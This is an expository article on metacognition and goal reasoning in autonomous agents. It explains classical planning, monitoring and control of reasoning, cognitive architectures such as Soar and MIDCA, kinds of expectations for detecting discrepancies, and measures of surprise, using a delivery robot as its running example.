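# Metacognitive Monitoring and Goal Management in Autonomous Agents

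## Agents, goals, plans and the loop from perception to action

An autonomous agent is a system that perceives its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person directing each step. Examples include delivery robots, spacecraft controllers and programs that write and test software. Such an agent reasons mostly about the world, including where things are and what to do next. Some agents also monitor and control their own reasoning, an ability called metacognition, so that they can intervene when their planning goes wrong. Some can also manage their goals, by forming goals nobody gave them or by setting aside or abandoning goals they already have. Both abilities build on a simpler agent that takes a goal from a user and works out how to reach it.

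The field of AI planning studies that simpler agent. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) dates the field to about 1966, when it arose from the need to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Shakey, one of the first robots built with AI technology, used a planner called STRIPS, and textbooks still teach the STRIPS notation for actions.

### The loop

Someone in room 2 of an office building has asked a delivery robot for a parcel that is waiting in the mail room. The robot's software turns readings from its camera and wheel sensors into a short description of the situation, which says that the robot and the parcel are both in the mail room. From this description and the request, the software selects the action of picking up the parcel, and the motors carry it out. Then the sensors take new readings and the cycle starts again.

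Researchers divide the loop from perception to action in different ways. *Goal Reasoning*, an overview by Aha (2018), uses four stages: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. For most purposes, three stages are enough: perceive, decide and act.

The robot's descriptions of its situation and its actions leave out nearly everything. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of textbook slides, gives the example of a service robot whose plan contains a single step for going from a room into the hall. The step ignores the door, but to carry it out, the robot has to identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp and turn it, and pull while backing away. Planning would be far too slow without such omissions, but they are also one source of problems.

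### The classical planning model

A state is a description of the world at one moment, in whatever terms the agent uses. An action turns one state into another. It has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. A goal is a condition that the agent is to bring about or keep true. A plan is a sequence of actions.

The classical model combines these in a state-transition system, Σ = (S, A, γ), where S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. The function γ (gamma) gives the state γ(s, a) that results from doing action a in state s. It is undefined when the preconditions of a do not hold in s. For example, the robot cannot pick up a parcel that is in another room. A planning problem P = (Σ, s₀, g) consists of the system, an initial state s₀ and a goal g. A plan π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ solves the problem if applying its actions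 in order from s₀ leads to a state that satisfies g.

Suppose the building has a mail room, a hall and room 2, with a door between each pair. Two variables describe every state: the robot's location, which has three possible values, and the parcel's location, which has four, since the parcel may also be on the robot. That makes 12 states. The robot has three types of action:

- take(parcel, x) requires the robot and the parcel to be at x. Afterwards the parcel is on the robot.
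- move(x, y) requires the robot to be at x and a door to connect x and y. Afterwards the robot is at y.
- put(parcel, x) requires the robot to be at x with the parcel on it. Afterwards the parcel is at x.

Whatever an action's effects do not mention stays as it was. The goal g is loc(parcel) = room2, and this plan solves the problem:

π = ⟨take(parcel, mail), move(mail, room2), put(parcel, room2)⟩

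| State | loc(robot) | loc(parcel) | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | mail | mail | take(parcel, mail) |
| s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁) | mail | robot | move(mail, room2) |
| s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂) | room2 | robot | put(parcel, room2) |
| s₃ = γ(s₂, a₃) | room2 | room2 | none, since g holds |

A planner finds such a sequence by searching a graph whose points are states and whose links are actions. A person could search a graph of 12 states on paper, but the number of states grows very quickly in real problems. Nau (2004), in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, describes a harbour with five locations, three piles, three robots and 100 containers, which has about 10²⁷⁷ states. Planners therefore generate states as they need them, but planning can still take longer than the agent can wait.

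### Goals, costs and rewards

A goal sorts states into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A cost is a number attached to an action, such as the minutes or money it takes. Suppose the door from the mail room to room 2 is a heavy fire door that takes the robot five minutes, while every other action takes one. The plan above then has three actions and takes seven minutes, while going through the hall has four actions and takes four minutes. Both plans are solutions, but in Nau's terms the direct plan is the shortest and the detour is optimal. The costs affect which plan the robot should prefer, but not what counts as delivering the parcel.

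A reward is a number that scores how good a state or action is, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible. Rewards can express trade-offs that a plain goal can't. *Agent Design Space*, a textbook chapter, describes a delivery robot that should bring mail when it arrives and coffee as soon as possible. Urgent messages take priority, and one user needs her coffee quickly when she asks for it. No single condition on the final state captures all of this. The chapter also describes a tutoring program that tries to maximise the probability that a student knows a concept. Because some uncertainty always remains, the program keeps teaching and testing, which greatly annoys the student. The designer can tell the program when to stop by assigning a number to the student's boredom.

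An agent can suspend or drop a goal such as "deliver the parcel" if its goals are stored individually, but a reward function need not contain any such separate item. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) point out in *Goals in Agent Systems* that an agent can behave as if it had goals without storing any. A programmer can supply fixed plans that achieve the goals, which then exist only in the specification. They argue for storing goals explicitly because plans fail in circumstances the programmer didn't foresee, and an agent that has only the plan then has no alternative.

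Two kinds of stored goal matter most here. An achievement goal is a condition to be reached, like having the parcel in room 2. A maintenance goal is a condition to be kept true, like having power. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, where ◇φ means that φ holds at some point and □φ means that φ always holds. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, another textbook chapter, defines achievement slightly more strictly and requires the condition to hold in the final state. If the robot leaves the parcel in room 2 and a passer-by then takes it, the delivery satisfies ◇φ but not the stricter definition.

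A single violation of a maintenance goal □φ makes it permanently unachievable, leaving the agent nothing to pursue. Many systems therefore use a weaker form, □(¬φ → ◇φ), which allows φ to fail as long as it later becomes true again. If φ is "battery above 20 percent", the battery may drop below that level as long as the robot then recharges it. Neither form of the goal is ever finished, so the robot has to keep checking it while working on other things.

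### Where the assumptions fail

The classical model is simple because it assumes a great deal. Nau's 2004 slides list eight assumptions, including that the agent always knows the state of the world and that actions take no time. The three that matter most for what follows are that each action has exactly one outcome, which the agent can predict; that only the agent's actions change the world; and that the user sets the goal, which does not change. Aha adds that in this formulation nobody monitors the plan while it runs.

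Now the robot has picked up the parcel and drives toward the door to room 2. According to γ, it should end up in room 2, but the door is locked and the robot is still in the mail room. The first assumption has failed, because the action did not have the effect predicted by the model. If the door was open when the robot made its plan and a caretaker locked it a minute later, the second assumption has failed as well. The robot may be unable to tell the two cases apart, since its sensors show the same thing in both. It detects only a discrepancy, a mismatch between what it expected and what it observes. Outside events can also help the robot. In one case Nau lists, someone puts the wanted object onto the robot, which makes the planned pick-up unnecessary.

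Researchers have extended the model to handle such cases by adding a set E of events outside the agent's control and letting γ return a set of possible next states instead of a single one, written γ: S × (A ∪ E) → 2ˢ. A planner can then prepare both for a door that opens and for one that doesn't. Its output may be a policy, which assigns an action to each state the agent could be in, instead of a fixed sequence of actions.

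A cancelled delivery is harder to deal with. The person in room 2 cancels while the robot is on its way, but every action still works as predicted. The robot puts the parcel down in room 2, g holds, and the plan has succeeded according to the model, although nobody wants the parcel. The coffee robot in *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* has the same problem, since it can deliver coffee to Sam whether or not Sam wants any. A richer γ does not help by itself, because the planner takes the objective as an input. Nau's 2004 slides describe ten ways of relaxing the assumptions, and the agent does not revise its own objective in any of them.

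The designer can avoid this problem by including the person's wish in the state. In the coffee example, "Sam wants coffee" is one of the variables, and a delivery makes it false. If the goal is for Sam to have no unmet wish for coffee, a cancellation also satisfies it and the robot can stop. This works for cancellations that the designer anticipated. Aha makes the general point that, given a complete function from situations to the right goals, an agent can choose a goal by looking it up. The interesting environments are those for which nobody can write that function.

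### Changing a plan, a goal or a way of reasoning

When something goes wrong, an agent can replace its plan π and keep the problem as it is, or it can replace its goal g. It can also change the model Σ or the procedure that turns problems into plans.

Changing the plan is the most familiar response, and Nau describes two basic loops for it. In the first, the agent makes a new plan after every action, which suits unpredictable surroundings but causes repeated pauses if the planner is slow. In the second, the agent keeps its plan for as long as a quick simulation predicts that it will still work. This saves effort, though the agent may miss a better plan that becomes available. The agent can also repair the old plan instead of discarding it, which makes sense if it has already made commitments, such as booking a lift. For the delivery robot, a repair means replacing move(mail, room2) with move(mail,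 hall) followed by move(hall, room2), while the goal stays the same.

The cancellation calls for a different goal, perhaps returning the parcel to the mail room, or perhaps no goal at all. A new goal usually requires a new plan, but an agent can change its plan without changing its goal, and agents that confuse the two behave badly. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, illustrate this with a hungry cat. The cat plans to reach food on a table by way of a chair. Someone moves the chair, so the cat sets off along a shelf instead, finds food there and eats it. The cat kept its goal when the first plan failed, then achieved it with the second plan only half done. If the person had moved the food instead of the chair, the cat would have completed its plan and still gone hungry. To distinguish these cases, Winikoff and colleagues write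 a goal as Goal(s, P, f), where s is the condition to achieve, P is a set of plans for achieving it and f is a condition under which the agent should give up. When a plan in P fails, that alone makes neither s nor f true, so the agent keeps trying.

This kind of persistence can leave the robot repeating a failed action. A planner switches to the detour through the hall only if its model allows for locked doors, and the model above has no variable for locks. After the failed attempt, the robot observes that it is in the mail room with the parcel on board, which is s₁ again. Given the same state, goal and γ, a planner that looks for the shortest plan returns the same two remaining actions, and the robot drives at the same door. Nau's first loop stops only when the planner finds no plan. Here the planner finds one every time, so the robot keeps trying until its battery is flat.

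When a planner has returned the same answer to the same question several times without any progress, changing the plan again does not help, and there is nothing wrong with the goal. An agent that keeps track of its planner's record can correct its model, switch to another planning method or call a person. This tracking belongs to the meta-level, the reasoning that monitors and controls the reasoning about the world, although a simple counter of failed attempts would also catch this particular fault.

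### Language-model agents

A language-model agent runs the same loop with different parts. A language model is a program trained to continue text. Developers make it an agent by running it in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and some form of memory. The model receives the user's request and a record of what has happened so far, then generates either an answer or a tool call. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the record, and the model generates again. Usually nobody writes down S, A or γ. The model's predictions about what a command will do come from its training, the goal is a sentence or two in the request, and the plan, if there is one, is often a to-do list the model has written. All of the robot's problems have counterparts here. An agent asked to repair a piece of software may lack permission to open a file it needs, the user may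 have deleted the feature in the meantime, or the agent may run the same broken command five times in a row. A classical planner keeps Σ, g and π in separate data structures, but a language-model agent may hold its goal, plan and reasoning in one long stretch of text, which can make it hard for an observer to tell which of them has changed.

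## What counts as a second layer of reasoning

The delivery robot at the locked door had no process to monitor its planner. Psychologists studying human memory described such a process, and many designers of artificial agents have adopted their description.

### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into two levels. The object level is reasoning about the world, which in their research meant learning and recalling facts. The meta-level is reasoning about the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level about what the object level is doing. Control is the flow down, through which the meta-level starts, continues, stops or changes an object-level process. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking gives the speaker no information about the other end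 of the line, so a system needs both monitoring and control to correct itself.

Their model also requires the meta-level to contain a model of the object level, such as a simulation of it. The object level has no model of the meta-level. Without this asymmetry, neither would be a meta-level. For example, two department heads who discuss their departments exchange information, but neither is above the other.

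A student preparing for an exam decides how well she needs to know each item, studies one, judges how well she has learned it, and continues until her judgment reaches the standard she set. The judgment is monitoring, and the decision to continue or stop is control. Control can follow a judgment that is badly wrong. In an earlier experiment that Nelson and Narens cite, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they then recalled only 49 percent. Nelson and Narens therefore treat people's reports about their own minds as readings from an imperfect instrument, which still matter because people act on them.

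### Strict and broad definitions

According to Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Metacognition*, nearly all theories of metacognition include some form of monitoring and control, but they disagree about what else the term covers. The strict definition, cognition about cognition, excludes even knowledge about one's own knowledge, because knowledge is not a process. The broadest definitions include any self-directed process.

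Kralik, Lee and colleagues (2018) define metacognition broadly in *Metacognition for a Common Model of Cognition*. They sort processes into perception, decision and action, and call a process metacognitive if and only if it takes input from, or sends output to, another process of the same type. They also list planning among the components of metacognition. Cox and colleagues object that this stretches the term for little benefit.

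For example, suppose one process in the delivery robot chooses the next parcel and sends its choice to the planner. Both are decision processes, so the planner passes the test, even though it reasons only about rooms and parcels. Kralik and colleagues have a partial defence, because the planning they list belongs to a higher control system that compares other control systems and estimates how likely each is to succeed. Such planning is about reasoning, so it would also satisfy the strict definition. But their test doesn't require that kind of planning, so the objection to the test holds, even if it is too harsh on their list.

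Psychologists have a similar dispute. The encyclopedia entry *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025) contrasts knowing what and how one thinks with merely being able to regulate one's thinking through feedback. Critics of the feedback view object that keeping one's balance would then seem to count as metacognition. Its defenders reply that metacognition involves assessing how well activities such as remembering and problem-solving are going, and that it also involves conscious feelings. Only the first part of this reply helps with artificial agents, since we cannot assume that a planner has feelings.

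For software, a definition in terms of models is easier to apply. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) call a system cognitive if it uses models of other systems to deal with them, and metacognitive if it uses models of itself to deal with itself. Models of the system's body don't count, so knowing the length of its arm doesn't make a robot metacognitive. The self-model can be simple, and statistics about the system's behavior may be enough.

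### Some hard cases

To apply the strict definition, one can ask what the incoming information describes and what the outgoing command changes.

| System | Monitors reasoning? | Controls reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it measures the room | No, it switches a heater |
| Robot that replans when a door is locked | No, it observes the door | Barely, by restarting the planner |
| Planner that switches algorithm after failing | Yes | Yes |
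| Program that logs its reasoning errors but never uses the log | Yes | No |
| Timer that stops every search after ten seconds | No | Yes |

The thermostat has a feedback loop, but it only senses and acts on the room, and it has no reasoning to monitor. The replanning robot comes closer to having a second layer because something restarts its planner, but the trigger is a fact about the door, so the strict definition puts the whole process at the object level. Adding a counter of identical failed plans would change that, because the count describes the planner's record.

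The planner that switches algorithm has both flows. Cox and colleagues list a change of reasoning method as one of three types of meta-level goal, along with changing the agent's goals and learning new knowledge. But the switch may be a single line of code that runs method B whenever method A returns nothing. Its "model" of the object level then records only success or failure, which is far simpler than the simulation Nelson and Narens had in mind. This is about the smallest system that could qualify.

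Nelson and Narens also describe a mechanism like the unused log, a "spylike" one that has information about a system but no control over it. If an engineer reads the log and repairs the program, the engineer supplies the control and is part of the complete loop. The log must also record the program's reasoning, and a list of doors that failed to open describes only the building. The timer is the opposite case because it has control without information, so it cuts off a search that was about to succeed as readily as a hopeless one.

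Monitoring with little control is common in current AI. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) reviews recent systems and finds that most detect and correct errors in a model's output, while very few regulate how much effort goes into a task. It also cites a theorem showing that, for classifiers with many labels, even a very accurate error detector may fail to raise overall accuracy. A poor detector can still be useful if it triggers the right response. In one system for mathematical problems, fewer than half of the detector's alarms were correct (precision 0.488), but the system used them to call a more powerful language model and reached an accuracy of 0.877.

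### After, during and before

Cox and colleagues distinguish three forms of metacognition by when they occur. Explanatory metacognition follows a failure of reasoning. For example, an agent expects to have a plan in memory once its planner has finished. If there is no plan, the meta-level looks for the cause and forms a goal to remove it, such as learning a missing fact about one of the agent's actions. A surprise in the world is not enough to start this process. A locked door is an ordinary discrepancy for the robot, and the meta-level responds only if the robot also tries and fails to explain why the door is locked.

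Immediate metacognition controls reasoning while it runs. For example, an agent may decide whether to continue a half-finished search, which raises the problem of how much time and computation further deliberation would take. Cox and colleagues leave immediate metacognition to future research.

In anticipatory metacognition, an agent predicts, before it starts planning, that its reasoning will fail. In Cox and colleagues' account, the trigger is a suspended goal, which the agent has set aside because of a problem such as a shortage of physical resources. Suppose the delivery robot has thirty parcels and enough battery to deliver ten. It can look for another robot able to take some of them, which saves it from planning deliveries it can't make. Suspending the goal and asking for help are object-level steps, but Cox and colleagues count reasoning about the other robot's knowledge and skills,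 in relation to the agent's own goals, as partly metacognitive.

### Separate modules or shared machinery

A cognitive architecture is a general design for an artificial mind that specifies its memories and basic processes but not its knowledge. Cox and colleagues treat metacognition as an add-on to such a design. Their architecture, MIDCA, has one processing cycle for the world and another for its own reasoning. CLARION, which combines symbolic and neural-network-style processing, also has a metacognitive module that selects learning and reasoning methods and adjusts settings such as learning rates.

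Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, propose adding metacognition without adding a module. The Common Model of Cognition describes what several leading architectures have in common. Working memory holds the agent's current situation and goals. Procedural memory holds knowledge about what to do, and on each cycle it selects one action that changes working memory. Declarative memory holds facts, and other modules handle perception and movement. Reasoning is a series of these cycles, and it is about whatever working memory contains. When working memory contains structures about the agent's own thinking, the reasoning is metacognition.

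The Common Model originally kept only the agent's goals and the state of its task in working memory, so Laird and colleagues propose three additions:

- Process-state buffers are areas of working memory with information about how each module is doing. They can show that a retrieval failed, that confidence in a result is low, or that memory seems to hold an answer it has not yet produced.
- Episodic memory stores the contents of working memory over time, so that the agent can later reconstruct how it reasoned.
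- Hypothetical states represent past or future situations. The agent must be able to apply its ordinary knowledge to them, and they must carry some mark that keeps it from confusing them with the present.

One of their examples is a one-armed robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator. When an instructor tells it to improve, the robot recalls a trace, a record of what it did, and finds that it closed the door after each item, then reopened it for the next. It imagines having just stored one item while others remain, and learns not to close the door in that situation. It does all this with its ordinary memories and learning mechanisms. But the fault it finds is in its behaviour at the refrigerator, so a strict reader could say that the example is more about acting than thinking.

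Soar, one of the architectures behind the Common Model, already has versions of all three additions. Its best-known mechanism for this is the impasse, which occurs when procedural memory doesn't determine the next action. Soar then creates a structure in working memory called a substate, which describes why the choice failed and provides a workspace for resolving it. Laird and colleagues give the example of a chess player who has run out of memorised opening moves. In the substate, the player tries the available moves on internal copies of the board and compares the results. Choosing a move resolves the impasse. Soar can also learn from the episode, so that a similar position later causes no impasse.

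The dispute about planning also arises in the chess example. Trying out moves is planning about chess, so Cox and colleagues would place it at the object level. Laird and colleagues call the episode metareasoning because it starts from a description of the agent's own failure to choose. The two groups can disagree about how much of the process to call metacognition even if they agree about every step.

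A separate module has several advantages. It can have access to the agent's full history and the knowledge that drives its behaviour, whereas the agent in the shared design can reason only about what reaches working memory. Engineers can attach it to an existing agent, as the designers of one family of systems in Nolte and colleagues' review do. They can also protect it, whereas in the shared design a fault in procedural memory may affect both the work and the checking. Laird and colleagues add that separate modules can run in parallel with ordinary reasoning, though MIDCA instead runs a whole metacognitive cycle after each phase of its object-level cycle.

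With shared machinery, the agent can apply all its abilities, including learning, to its own thinking, and developers don't have to build those abilities twice. Designs that separate the two levels lend some support to this argument. MIDCA goes through the same phases at both levels, and Meta-AQUA, a program that explains events in stories, uses the same algorithm to explain its own failures of understanding. *Metareasoning as an Integral Part of Commonsense and Autocognitive Reasoning*, which describes a conversational agent that reasons about itself, also argues that the two kinds of reasoning need not be on entirely different levels. The drawback of sharing is that the two kinds of reasoning compete for time, since procedural memory selects one action per cycle and a cycle spent on the agent's own thinking can't be spent on the task.

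Laird and colleagues support their proposal with worked examples but report no experiments. Cox and colleagues concede that metacognition doesn't strictly require a separate module.

### The regress of monitors

If reasoning needs a monitor, the monitor may need one too, and so on without end. Philosophers raise this objection to one way of explaining the mind. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, discusses the idea of the mind as a control centre where something like a little person watches the scene and gives directions. Explaining how the little person thinks requires another little person inside it. The objection works only if the monitor must be as intelligent as what it monitors. A counter of failed plans needs no intelligence, so an explanation can stop there.

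Engineers worry, more practically, that a monitor can break down just as a planner can. Nelson and Narens allow for more than two levels but see no need for them in their own work. Most designers also stop at two and accept that a faulty monitor may go unnoticed. Nolte and colleagues describe SALS, an architecture with five layers, each monitoring the one below, but nothing monitors the top layer. Kennedy and Sloman instead built a system with two meta-levels that monitor each other, so each can repair the other if it is damaged. Even there, a damaged meta-level can't check its partner's repairs to it, and a third would have to.

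The shared design avoids the tower of modules because an agent that can reason about its own reasoning can use the same steps to reason about that second layer too. But it also leaves the agent without an independent check. No design guarantees that every fault will be detected, so designers have to decide whether another monitor would catch enough errors to justify adding it.

### How existing architectures record their own reasoning

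Nolte and colleagues systematically reviewed architectures that keep a record of their own reasoning over time and use that record to perform better. They searched 16 databases, found 5,689 results and removed the duplicates. Five of them screened the rest, and one person judged each result unless it was doubtful. They kept 101 reports and put 20 questions to each, such as what the system records, how it uses the record and whether anyone has tested it. The reports cover about 36 architectures, though the count varies from 35 to 37 within the paper.

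Fifty-four percent of the architectures separate an object level from a single meta-level, as Nelson and Narens did, and nearly a fifth use shared machinery. Researchers in the field seem to keep starting again, since only a third of the named architectures in the review build on an earlier one, and the reports use many different names for the stored record. "Trace" is the most common name, appearing in 21 of 35 architectures, but including the word in the search terms may have inflated its share.

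Most of the architectures store symbols, such as a label for an inference together with its input and result. Some attach numbers to the symbols, such as a degree of confidence. Designers also have to decide how much to keep, because a complete record takes a lot of space to store and time to search, while a thin one may omit the cause of a failure. Soar can save a snapshot of its working memory on every cycle, but it leaves out its own retrievals from episodic memory because including them would make the snapshots extremely large. Metacat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters, keeps only the few dozen events out of hundreds that it rates as important. Its predecessor, Copycat, could propose the same wrong answer repeatedly. Metacat finds such repetition in its record and makes the ideas behind the wrong answer less likely to come up again.

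Evidence that these records help is thin. The review found tests that compared the same agent with and without its record for only six of the architectures. Five of the six did better with the record. One was a tutoring system that recommended learning materials as more and more of them became unavailable, and 98 percent of its recommendations were valid with the record, compared with 71 percent without it. The sixth, a model in the ACT-R architecture, generally did worse at a problem-solving task when it learned from its record, and did better only when the problems were randomised or smaller. The comparison makes little sense for some systems. SCADS, which models how young children discover ways of adding numbers, learns by analysing its record and would probably stop learning without it.

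None of the tests compared one architecture with another, so they can't show whether separate modules work better than shared machinery. Nearly all took place in small artificial settings. The review found only one real-world experiment, in which a robot played games about as hard as tic-tac-toe.

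## Expectations and surprise

An agent can detect that something has gone wrong only if it has predicted what should have happened. Such a prediction is called an expectation, and it describes what should be true in the world or in the agent's memory if things go as intended. Expectations about the world come mostly from the model that the agent plans with. When a planner works out that move(mail, room2) takes a robot from s₁ to s₂, it predicts what the robot should observe afterwards, and it can include this expectation with the plan. The robot detects discrepancies by comparing its expectations with its observations as it acts.

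The agent also has to choose which predictions to check. It will miss failures if it checks too few, but checking too many makes it stop for changes that don't affect its plan. Each observation may also use time and power.

### What each kind of expectation catches

Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, sort expectations by how much of the plan they cover:

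- Immediate expectations cover the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next one.
- State expectations cover the whole state that the model predicts at this point in the plan.
- Informed expectations cover the accumulated effects of all actions so far, except those that a later action has undone.
- Regression expectations cover whatever the rest of the plan and the goal still require.

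Suppose the delivery robot has to leave the parcel in room 2 and then return to the mail room, and its model now has a variable for the lock on each door. The fire door between the mail room and room 2 opens only from the mail-room side, so the robot comes back through the hall:

π = ⟨take(parcel, mail), move(mail, room2), put(parcel, room2), move(room2, hall), move(hall, mail)⟩

The robot has completed the fourth action and is in the hall. Meanwhile, someone has carried the parcel out of room 2. The robot's last move had the right effect and nothing blocks its next one, so its immediate expectations hold. It drives back to the mail room and reports a successful delivery.

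The robot can detect the theft by using informed expectations. It starts with an empty set and updates it after each action aᵢ with infᵢ = (infᵢ₋₁ − del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ), where add(a) is what action a makes true and del(a) is what it makes false. The third action added "parcel in room 2" and no later action in the plan has removed it, so the robot still checks that the parcel is there.

Regression expectations also detect it, but the agent computes them backwards from the goal, with regᵢ₋₁ = (regᵢ − add(aᵢ)) ∪ pre(aᵢ) and regₙ = g. The goal g is to have the parcel in room 2 and the robot in the mail room. The final move puts the robot in the mail room, so the agent replaces that condition with the move's preconditions. The table also includes two other events that could happen while the robot is in the hall.

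| Kind | What the robot checks in the hall | Parcel taken from room 2 | Mail-room door locked | Fire door locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Robot in hall, mail-room door unlocked | Missed | Caught | Ignored |
| State | Everything in the model | Caught | Caught | False alarm |
| Informed | Robot in hall, parcel in room 2 | Caught | Missed | Ignored |
| Regression | Robot in hall, parcel in room 2, mail-room door unlocked | Caught | Caught | Ignored |

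Regression does best here, and its conditions are the smallest set that guarantees the rest of the plan will work. But it needs an explicit goal and a complete plan, and many agents lack one or the other. Some choose one action at a time. Others use hierarchical planners, which break a task such as "do the mail round" into smaller tasks without stating which final conditions matter. For agents that know their plan but not its goals, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe "Goldilocks" expectations. The agent accumulates effects to the end of the plan, treats the result as the goal and regresses from there, so it also protects side effects that nobody wanted.

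Regression has another weakness if the agent has to replan, because some of the regressed conditions may be needed only for the old plan. Informed expectations stay useful however the agent reaches its goal, provided that its past actions were relevant to that goal.

Hierarchical plans also let an agent check conditions for whole tasks as well as single actions. In a strategy game, an action may require only that the agent has a unit in a region, while the larger task requires control of the region, meaning the opponent has no units there. When an opposing unit arrives, the action's expectations still hold but the task's do not. An agent that checks both can react before it commits to moves that turn out badly.

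### Testing the kinds against each other

*Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) compares several kinds of expectations in two simulated worlds. Agents with goal-driven autonomy detect a discrepancy, explain it, form a goal in response if necessary and choose which goal to pursue. In Marsworld, the agent has to send a signal by activating enough beacons, flares and fires, any of which may later go out. It sees its own square and the adjacent ones without penalty, but incurs a one-unit penalty for checking any object farther away. In Blockscraft, the agent builds a ten-block tower while unseen agents add and remove blocks, and it sees only the top two blocks of each tower without penalty.

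In the first experiment, each agent stopped as soon as it believed it had reached its goal. Over 1,000 random scenarios in each world, agents that checked only preconditions or immediate expectations failed to achieve most of their goals. Agents with informed expectations achieved all of theirs, as did "eager" agents, which checked everything they had recorded about the world, but sensing took the eager agents much more effort. The comparison left out regression because the agents could not see enough of the world to plan ahead.

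In the second experiment, when an agent believed it had finished, it verified the goal and continued if necessary, so every agent eventually succeeded. The agents differed only in how much they sensed. Dannenhauer and colleagues also varied how often the agents checked their informed expectations. The table gives average sensing as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| What the agent checked | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
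|---|---|---|
| Preconditions only | 15.05 | 13.26 |
| Immediate | 15.68 | 16.04 |
| Informed, after every action | 9.63 | 20.38 |
| Informed, every 5 actions | 3.22 | 4.64 |
| Informed, every 20 actions | 7.34 | 8.11 |

Checking after every action wastes effort because few conditions change at once. An agent that checks too rarely often believes it has finished when it has not, and spends extra effort finding out. In Blockscraft, constant informed checking took more effort on average than checking preconditions alone, although the precondition-only agent used more effort in total because of a few very demanding scenarios. The best interval presumably depends on how fast the world changes, which the agent may not know in advance.

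### Numbers and uncertain outcomes

A rover that expects to have exactly 7 units of fuel left will find a discrepancy almost every time it checks. To avoid this, some earlier systems projected a range of values forward as part of their state expectations, but in 2019 Muñoz-Avila and colleagues knew of no equivalent for informed or regression expectations. Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila provided one, also based on intervals, in *Computing Numeric Expectations for Cognitive Agents*. Their rover starts with 10 units and uses between 0.9 and 1.1 per move. After three moves, its informed expectation is that it has between 6.7 and 7.3 units. With one move left, its regression expectation is only that it has at least 1.1 units. If damage has left the rover with 5 units, regression detects no discrepancy because the rover can still finish, but 5 units is below the informed range, which shows that something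 is wrong with the rover.

Later experiments used 200 trials in numerical versions of Marsworld and Blockscraft. In Marsworld, agents using regression expectations burned the most fuel because they noticed damage only once the plan had become impossible. Agents using informed expectations failed in 27 percent of trials in Marsworld and 29 percent in Blockscraft. Such agents had always reached their goals in the earlier experiments, where every agent also checked an action's preconditions before carrying it out. The numerical version left out this check, so an agent might try to light a beacon after losing the fuel for it. Agents that checked informed and regression expectations together never failed in either world.

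When an action has several possible outcomes, the agent can accept any of them as an expected effect and add the one that occurred to its informed expectations. Regression expectations are harder to adapt, because a condition may matter on some future paths and not on others. In *Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations in Nondeterministic Domains*, Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila weight each condition by the share of branches that need it, and count a violation as a discrepancy if it cuts off more than half of the remaining paths.

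In one test, an agent built a ten-block tower while an arsonist set blocks on fire. Each attempt to stack a block was as likely to knock over the whole tower as to succeed. The agent with Goldilocks expectations never failed, but agents with immediate or regression expectations failed nearly every time, because neither kind of expectation, as tested, included the blocks already in the tower. Those agents carried out ten actions and stopped, whether or not a tower was standing.

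The share of branches is a poor guide if some outcomes are much more likely than others. *Computing Policy's Regression Expectations in Probabilistic Domains* (Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila, 2020) uses known probabilities instead. In its version, stacking works 90 percent of the time and has an 8 percent chance of knocking off the block below, which the agent would then have to stack again. There is therefore an 8 percent chance that it matters whether the lower block is on fire. But a threshold on probability alone doesn't account for how bad an outcome would be. With a threshold of one half, the agent would carry on despite a 40 percent chance of losing a spacecraft, which few operators would want.

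### Two measures of surprise

The expectations described so far either hold or fail. An agent that assigns probabilities to events can also measure how surprising an event is, usually in one of two ways.

The improbability of an event e is −log₂ P(e), measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has an improbability of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. Bayesian surprise, a measure proposed by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, is the distance that the event moves the agent's beliefs. If h ranges over the agent's hypotheses, it is

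Σₕ P(h | e) log₂ [P(h | e) / P(h)].

Suppose a door is faulty with probability 0.1. A faulty door sticks with probability 0.8 and a sound one with probability 0.02. The robot pushes the door and it sticks. The probability of this was 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098, so its improbability is about 3.35 bits. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in a fault rises from 0.1 to 0.08 / 0.098, or about 0.82. The Bayesian surprise is

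0.82 log₂ (0.82 / 0.1) + 0.18 log₂ (0.18 / 0.9) ≈ 2.05 bits,

using unrounded values. If the door sticks again on a second, independent push, the improbability is only about 0.61 bits and the shift in belief about 0.25, because the robot already suspects a fault.

Even a faulty door does not always stick, and a sound one rarely does, so the event is somewhat improbable under either hypothesis. Averaged over the robot's new beliefs, this improbability is 1.30 bits. Subtracting it from 3.35 bits leaves the Bayesian surprise of 2.05 bits.

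Random television noise can be highly improbable without changing what a viewer believes. On a screen of 10,000 pixels, each independently black or white with equal probability, any exact pattern has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so every frame has an improbability of 10,000 bits. But a viewer who knows that the channel is showing noise learns nothing about it from another frame, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. If the viewer expected the news, the first frame does produce Bayesian surprise, because it changes their belief about what is on. An agent designed to seek improbable observations could watch the noise forever, while one that seeks Bayesian surprise would soon stop watching.

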